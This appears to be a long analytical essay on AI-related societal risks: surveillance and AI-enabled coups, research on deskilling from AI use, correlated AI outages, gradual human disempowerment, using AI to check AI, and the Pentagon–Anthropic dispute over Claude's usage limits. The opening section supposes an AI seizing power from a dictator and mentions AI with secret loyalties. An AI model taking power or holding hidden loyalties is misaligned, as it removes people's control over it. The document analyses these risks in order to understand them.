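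Dissidents can use AI as well. A model on a laptop can translate foreign news, check a leaked document or help a small group run a campaign that once needed a large staff. But the state usually has more computing power, and it can search everyone's data while its opponents see only their own. It can also cut off the internet or arrest anyone caught with a forbidden program. AI probably helps dissidents more where the government is weak or divided than where it has firm control.

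A dictator would also have to trust his own AI systems. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take that power, since few people would be left to keep it under control. 80,000 Hours thinks this fear might deter some plotters. If the AI did take power from him, his dictatorship would end, but people would have lost control to the AI, which would be little better.

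### Surveillance or concentrated power?

Surveillance did not save the East German government, because the people with guns wouldn't use them. Surveillance alone would also do little to stop an invasion or settle who succeeds the dictator. The permanent dictatorship that these writers fear also needs loyal automated forces, and a worldwide one needs a huge lead over every rival. *Here Are The Pathways* treats better surveillance as only one of several routes from an AI-enabled coup to totalitarian rule, alongside secret loyalties, open loyalties, and AI that faithfully serves bad values.

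80,000 Hours has changed its emphasis in the same direction. In July 2026 its website's menu listed extreme power concentration among the world's core problems and didn't mention stable totalitarianism. The broader term also covers a company that grows richer than most governments, or a small group that makes every important decision without needing surveillance.

The lock-in argument is therefore mainly about concentrated power, so only the part of the risk that would disappear without mass surveillance should count as a danger of surveillance in the ranking. Nobody has estimated that part, but if ending mass surveillance would cut a 0.3 percent risk by a third, surveillance would account for 0.1 percentage points.

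It also affects what to do. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They want developers to check AI for secret loyalties and train it to obey the law. A privacy law would do none of this. But their proposals are designed for democracies, and a dictator already in power would have no reason to adopt them.

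In existing dictatorships, surveillance may matter most because it is available first. Governments can already buy cameras and cheap AI to read messages, while reliable robot soldiers may be years or decades away. In the example regime with a 4 percent yearly risk, ending resistance at home extended its likely life from 17 years to 34. That is far from permanent, but it could be long enough for the ruler to replace human soldiers, who might refuse to shoot, with robots.

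## Whether people lose skills when AI does the work

Most people hand work to AI to save time. Researchers have measured three different effects of this on people's skills, which public debate often merges. People may perform worse just after they lose access to an AI they were using. They may learn less about something new if an AI helps them with it. Or they may slowly lose a skill they already had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. An hour-long experiment can detect the first two effects, but only a study of experienced people over months or years can show that an established skill has declined.

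### Colonoscopy

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

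In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were now missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients.

The patients came from different months and weren't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come or how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial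 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American specialists, points out that inspection time can strongly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The doctors may have found fewer because they were busier and spent less time on each inspection.

Chance may also have contributed to the decline. The two clinics with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per patient, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

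Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were looking less carefully in general. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since the number of unaided colonoscopies fell by less than a fifth. A change in attention is more plausible, since Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. The doctors may have stopped searching the whole screen without losing the ability to do it.

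A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any loss is temporary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
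|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Norwegians had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on some days during the period when their unaided work got worse.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have improved enough through ordinary practice to hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

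The evidence that AI has eroded doctors' established skills is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study. There is also a little evidence in the other direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the work of six endoscopists and reported better results from those who had trained with AI.

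### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised.

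The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigation step came next or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

A 2009 accident shows how serious such a failure can be. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had no trouble moving the controls, but they never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. They had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, so automation may not have been what weakened their skills.

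Casner and colleagues also couldn't show cause, because they didn't test the pilots before their years with automation. Some may never have been good at the tasks they failed. Still, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as the best-established model of how automation affects skill, and the pattern makes sense, because a pilot who watches an autopilot still sees the instruments but no longer has to work out what to do next. Generative AI can take over a much larger share of that kind of thinking.

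### Working without AI a few minutes later

People can also do worse once AI is taken away, long before a skill has had time to fade. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with access to a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

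That experiment probably exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who got answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment they screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 percent for the chatbot's users against 77 percent for the others. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the chatbot's users got 76 percent right and the others 89 percent.

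People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The chatbot's users had had less practice, and the last problems may have felt more tedious without its help. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist, whereas a doctor with a patient would have a much stronger reason. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

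How easily an AI gives answers seems to affect whether people lose skills. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 people, but their assistant gave only guidance unless someone asked for the solution. People who had this assistant later scored 62 percent without it, while those who never had an assistant scored 65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 percent of the assistant's users ever asked for a full answer. In the second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 61 percent said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers, and they did worst afterwards. People who had asked it for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone.

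There is fairly good evidence that an AI which gives people answers can cause a small drop in performance, because these experiments were randomised and Liu and colleagues found the drop three times. The evidence on hints is weaker because people chose how to use the chatbot.

### Learning with AI

Trainees who rely on AI risk never learning a skill in the first place, which is called never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to PPC Land. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the company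 had little reason to want this result.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Failing to learn how to find errors matters because programmers need that skill to check code that an AI has written.

Quiz scores varied widely among people who used the assistant. Those who let it write all the code, or relied on it to fix every bug, averaged less than 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more. But Shen and Tamkin's groups had only two to seven people each, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

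School students can show the same pattern. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other was a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer. Both helped students solve far more practice problems. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, and they didn't realise it had set them back. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

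Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use ordinary chatbots did better on tests taken without AI, both immediately afterwards and a week later. The few who had the AI write for them lost their advantage within the week.

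The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered about 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would start using them a term earlier than the rest. The tools included exam practice, simulated clients to interview and tutors that questioned students instead of answering them. Students' scores improved on exams taken without AI.

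The next table shows these results on a common scale, in standard deviations. A loss of 0.19 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

| Learners | Type of AI | Effect on a test without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 52 programmers | Assistant that could write the solution | −0.74 |
| 839 school students in all | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| The same school experiment | Guarded tutor | −0.01 |
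| 211 undergraduates | Ordinary chatbots | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |
| 7,200 university students | Tools designed by instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The type of tool can't explain all the differences, since studies of ordinary chatbots found both a loss and a gain. People's aims may matter as much. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as quickly as possible. Contractor and Reyes told the undergraduates that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Most workplaces are closer to the programmers' situation.

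The true effect in the university trial could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a standard deviation, and the trial was too small to show which of the many tools worked. Students in the comparison classes were presumably free to use chatbots on their own. If so, the trial compared well-designed AI with whatever students would have used anyway, and did not test whether AI is better than no AI.

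AI can clearly either reduce or increase learning, but its average effect in ordinary use is much less certain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and linked generative AI to less study time and less learning. Such records can't rule out that other changes in how students worked could explain the link, and four of the researchers work for the company that owns the platform. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while usage data cover enormous numbers of people but don't record what they learn.

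### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that the most worrying results come from the shortest studies. Liu and colleagues' experiments took about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour. The university trial measured learning over whole terms and found gains, while the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss over many months. But the university instructors had also designed their tools to help students learn, so the studies differed in more than duration. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework.

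People at work may also learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, although junior lawyers did not. Unlike a beginner, an expert can compare the AI's draft with what they would have written. If this pattern is common, AI may help people who already have a skill while making it harder for others to learn one.

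Research on calculators is somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But the earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, found that sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills among average fourth graders, who are still learning arithmetic. The later review, by Aimee Ellington, found the clearest gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though she found no harm.

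Another review, of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked the use of digital technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence that technology protects the mind, because people whose minds are already failing may stop using computers. By contrast, a study of satellite navigation found that drivers who relied on it more had worse spatial memory. Their memory also declined more steeply over three years, but the researchers retested only 13 people.

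A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Generative AI can also make that decision and write up the answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* presents this as a good reason to think that AI might break with the historical pattern, but calls the idea a hypothesis with limited support so far.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, a hospital that used AI for every patient could find more adenomas even if its doctors got worse at working alone. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the trials may overstate the benefit, because exposure to AI may already have made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou answers that this is hard to judge without knowing which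 doctors in each trial had used AI before.

It makes more sense to decide which skills to preserve than to preserve them all. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because a programmer can easily look up the exact wording of a command. Finding errors in code is still worth learning, and so is recognising an adenoma that the AI has missed. Employers and society as a whole will have to decide how many people must keep such skills.

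### Remedies

The best-known result comes from the Turkish school, where a tutor that withholds answers almost eliminated the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that this does not prove the tutor improved learning, because students who used it did no better in the exam than students without AI. The paper also describes a university physics trial in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. So a good tutor may improve learning as well as prevent harm, at least in the short term.

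OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer learning modes that rely on guiding questions, but students can turn them off or open another chatbot. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change how people used an AI assistant without restricting it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note on how much of the work the assistant had done, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. On the later test without AI, people who had seen the notes averaged about 66 percent, compared with about 60 percent for those who had used the assistant without notes.

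This is promising but uncertain. The improvement in test scores passed a one-sided statistical test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, but would have narrowly failed the usual two-sided one. People who saw the notes also did no better than those who had practised without AI, so the notes may have prevented a loss without adding anything. Another group could earn more points by solving problems with less help. They used the assistant less but didn't score higher on the test, so discouraging people from using AI may not be enough.

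The third remedy, regular practice without AI, is the most obvious and has the least direct evidence. The best comparison is with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a skill that hospital staff seldom use but sometimes need urgently. In a trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned staff to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent of those who practised every six months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year.

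Frequent short practice can evidently preserve a rarely used skill, but lack of practice may not be the problem for people who use AI every day. The Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If the cause was inattention, doing more colonoscopies without AI might not help unless someone also measured the doctors' results and told them how they were doing.

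Practice without AI also has to be enforced. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens. Enforcement is harder with students at home than in a clinic that can switch off its AI for the day, so students need a reason to keep it off themselves.

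## When lost skills would endanger a whole society

Lost skills could cause a catastrophe only if many people lost abilities that society can't do without and something stopped them from relearning in time. If doctors get slightly worse at finding adenomas, by contrast, the harm comes one patient at a time, and hospitals have years to notice the trend.

Lost skills could endanger a whole society in two ways. An accident or attack might make AI services fail everywhere at once, when too few people could do the work themselves. Or the AI might keep working while people lost the ability to judge and correct it, so that they lost control without any breakdown.

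### When AI services fail together

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but it is unusual to lose all three at once (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 complaints in the United States, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, while some Grok services had problems for three and a half hours.

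Rival services can depend on the same equipment. Grok's developer said its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to the partners that used it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was renting a data centre from the same company for $1.25 billion a month, as Constantin (2026) had reported in June in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. But nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. A clearer case came in November 2025, when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026).

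Shared equipment makes backups much less useful. Suppose a hospital can switch between three AI services, each down 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the hospital will be without any AI for about 30 seconds a year. If failures at a shared supplier also take down all three 0.1 percent of the time, that rises to almost nine hours.

According to *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026), the September outage was short, and Google never reported an official outage for Gemini. The outage showed that competing services can fail together, but it was a poor test of whether people can manage without AI because most users could wait.

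Italy provided a longer test in 2023, when its privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work by Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the less experienced ones improved. This is only mildly reassuring, because ChatGPT was four months old and few people could have lost a skill by relying on it.

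In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. This human fallback worked because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them.

Lost skills could lead to catastrophe only if AI failed for weeks and the failure affected food, power or medicine. Anything that disabled AI everywhere for that long would probably damage electricity and communications too. Lost skills would then make an existing disaster worse, much as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative path.

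### Why firms keep too few people in practice

A human fallback costs money every day but is useful only occasionally. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that has to decide how much of a task to give to a worker and how much to leave to an AI. The AI does the task better whenever it works, so involving the worker reduces output today. But a worker who isn't involved loses skill, and the firm will need that skill when the AI fails.

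In the model, workers learn by staying involved and by handling the cases where the AI fails. Their skill holds steady when their level of involvement is γ / (φπ + γ), where γ is how fast unused skill erodes, φ is how fast people learn and π is the chance that the AI fails. The table uses γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, from one of Singh and colleagues' examples.

| Chance that the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep skill steady |
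|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

When the AI rarely fails, workers get little practice at coping without it, so they need to be involved in almost everything to stay skilled. Yet the firm has less reason to involve them, because it will seldom need their skill. Their involvement wouldn't have to rise if they learned just as much from working alongside a functioning AI, or could practise in a simulator.

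A sensible firm could leave society exposed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a power company can spend $100,000 a year to keep its engineers able to run the grid by hand. Without that skill, an AI failure would cost the company $2 million and its customers $50 million. If the chance of a failure is 10 percent a year, the spending saves the company an average of $200,000 a year, so it is worthwhile. If better AI cuts the chance to 2 percent, the spending saves the company only $40,000 a year, so the company stops it and its customers face an expected loss of $1 million a year.

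The problem is worse when workers can leave. Suppose the chance of a failure is still 10 percent, but there is a 60 percent chance that rivals will hire the engineers away before it happens. The expected saving then falls from $200,000 to $80,000, which is less than the practice costs. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay for skills a worker can use anywhere, so workers have to pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages.

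Singh and colleagues found that a firm can gain by relying on other firms to train workers if workers care little about which job will build their skills. In one example with two identical firms, one keeps its workers fully involved, while the other leaves everything to AI and benefits when the first firm's trained workers move to it. The second firm earns about 4 percent more per worker. However, the AI in that example fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so the example shows that free-riding can be profitable but not that it usually is.

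Competition for staff may also lead firms to offer more practice if workers strongly prefer jobs that build their skills, though mainly to people who are already skilled. Some employers are also aware of the danger. Singh and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and report that Shell makes early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI.

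Even firms that keep enough skilled people to handle their own failures may not have enough when many firms have failures at once. Suppose ten power companies each keep five engineers who can work by hand, and a failure at any company requires 20. If one company has a failure, it can borrow the other 15. If all ten have failures together, they need 200 engineers and have 50. No single company has much reason to prepare for that, which is a good argument for regulation. A rule that applied to every company would also stop firms from gaining an advantage by skipping manual practice. Aviation regulators already require airline pilots to train and take tests regularly in simulators.

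Even a reliable AI may not make human skills unnecessary as a fallback, although few people worry that hardly anyone can navigate by the stars. Fewer failures can still do more harm in total if each one is worse because nobody has practised for it. Ten failures in a century that kill 100 people each do less harm than one that kills 5,000. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", in which more reliable systems leave their operators less able to step in.

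The objection is still right about most tasks. Paying people to stay in practice would be wasteful where a failure would be mild, or where a second AI or simpler software could do the job. The case for a human fallback is strongest where a failure would kill people within days and the same event could also disable the backups.

### Losing control without a failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI never broke down or staged a takeover. Their argument has roughly four steps:

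1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and cooperation.
2. AI will replace people in more and more of this work.
3. As these systems need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases will also lose some of their influence.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, until people can no longer reverse them.

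Government is perhaps the clearest case. A state that depends on wage taxes and on human soldiers and clerks has a practical reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work and its owners paid the taxes, that reason would be much weaker. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since they need less from their citizens and have often been less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive even when the state depends less on its citizens.

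Losses of influence could spread because influence in one area often depends on influence in another. People who no longer earned wages would have less money to spend, so companies would pay less attention to what they wanted. People without wages would also have less to offer political parties, which might then do less to protect their incomes.

Deskilling first enters this argument through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to spend years training for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. The profession then runs short of people, which makes AI more attractive even if it isn't yet good enough to replace them.

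Losing the skill to supervise AI could also endanger a society. According to Singh and colleagues, AI generates about three-quarters of Google's new code and engineers approve it. An engineer who can't follow the code may still have the authority to reject it, but wouldn't know when to. The same could happen to a minister who signs an AI-written budget or a judge who signs an AI-written ruling. People would formally be in charge, but their decisions would depend on systems they couldn't question.

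If everybody recovered their lost skills overnight, that would solve most of the problem posed by a simultaneous AI failure. It would do much less about gradual disempowerment, because AI would still be cheaper than human workers. Engineers could spot AI's mistakes again, but they would have little bargaining power. Most of the danger of gradual disempowerment therefore comes from people no longer being needed, and only the part that comes from people no longer understanding the work should count as a harm of deskilling.

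In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He notes that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only makes things worse, as if nobody would meaningfully oppose the slide towards catastrophe. But people organise, and they may act long before AI reaches the level they fear. Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself be among the greatest disruptions.

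People have often resisted new technology, which supports Jedlička's objection, and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT shows that a government can block a popular AI product. But resistance has to come while people still have bargaining power. Workers can win concessions when an employer needs them, and voters can demand a change in the law if they understand what has gone wrong. If people slowly lose both that leverage and that understanding, there may be no obvious moment to act. Jedlička's objection makes an unopposed decline much less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

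### Can AI help people check AI?

People may not need to match an AI's skill to supervise it. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and software can do some of the checking. For example, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, even if no person could have found the proof. Someone still has to check that the proven theorem is the one they wanted.

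Most decisions have no equivalent of a proof checker, and the evidence on people working with AI is discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied greatly, and most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. The experiments also tested whether people improve AI's decisions, not whether a second AI can help people find the first one's mistakes.

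Kulveit and colleagues also warn that human review may come to depend on more AI. A person who relies on one model to check another has to decide whether to trust the checker. They can test it by planting mistakes and counting how many it catches. If it catches 95 out of 100, they have some evidence that it works, even if they couldn't do the checking themselves. But somebody has to know enough to plant realistic mistakes, and the checker might do worse on errors that nobody thought to include. AI can therefore greatly reduce the number of experts a society needs for supervision, but probably not to zero.

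### When people could no longer relearn

People can regain most skills, usually faster than they first learned them, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear lasting loss after doctors stopped using AI. But relearning takes time, which a society may not have if its AI systems fail suddenly. Even a fully reversible loss can then be deadly, because a patient who needs treatment tonight can't wait three months for a doctor to recover the skill.

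Over longer periods, the main constraint is the number of teachers. Suppose a profession stops training people today, and its members are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. Half will have retired in 20 years and all in 40. Their skills may fade sooner if AI does the work in the meantime.

Rebuilding can still be fairly quick if some teachers remain. Suppose each can train five people in five years, and the trainees then become teachers. A country that started with 1,000 teachers would have more than 100,000 skilled people after 15 years. One that started with 10 would need 30 years. Losing 99 percent of the teachers would only double the time, but this method can't work if none are left.

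People would then have to rediscover the skill, as American weapons engineers did with a secret material called Fogbank. The United States made it for nuclear warheads until the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material had faults. They eventually found that modern cleaning had removed an essential impurity from the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even good records might have left it out.

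The recovery took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, but it succeeded. The engineers had a large budget, a working industry around them and old samples to compare with their own. A society trying to recover hundreds of skills at once during a crisis would have none of these advantages. It might still have AI, which could be an excellent teacher if copies survived on local computers. Students could safely use it to learn skills whose results are easy to see, such as repairing a pump. Learning from an AI how to judge AI would be riskier, because the teacher might pass on the mistakes its students needed to catch.

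Relearning could also fail while many teachers were still alive. A young person might need ten years to become a surgeon or an engineer who can work without AI, and few would spend that long learning a skill that no employer wanted. Unless governments or employers paid for such training while the AI was still working well, the last teachers could retire without passing on their skills.

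## How each danger changes the others

A government that fears a rival may loosen its own limits on surveillance, and an officer who can't judge an AI's advice may approve a strike that starts a war. One danger can also reduce another. Some people defend surveillance as protection against weapons of mass destruction, and military strength as protection against dictatorship.

### Rivalry and surveillance at home

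Military rivalry weakened limits on American surveillance long before AI. From 1945 to 1975, in a programme called SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of telegrams entering or leaving the United States, without warrants. The companies worried that this was illegal, so in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the government wouldn't prosecute. At the programme's height, analysts picked out about 150,000 messages a month to read. After a Senate inquiry exposed the programme, Congress tightened the limits again with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, while the Cold War was still going on.

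The closest current case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks with Claude, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

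In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. The second argument is strong because American agencies can already buy location records without a warrant, and using a model to combine such records for millions of people might well be lawful.

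The demand was part of the arms race. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before.

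### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that control of the military should rest with the elected president, who commands the armed forces, and not with the unelected head of an AI company. A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. He said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for any exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

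The government's lawyer warned in court in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital technology.

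Anthropic replied that it can't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection to the operation. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The designation went much further, because it also kept other companies from using Claude in their work for the military.

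This reply is persuasive about the penalty, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about control. A company that can refuse surveillance work on principle can also refuse work that most voters want done. The company's own limits on surveillance are a poor substitute for a law, and they matter mainly because Congress hasn't passed one.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate one.

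On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. The government had since backed away from the memo's claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to impose its limits.

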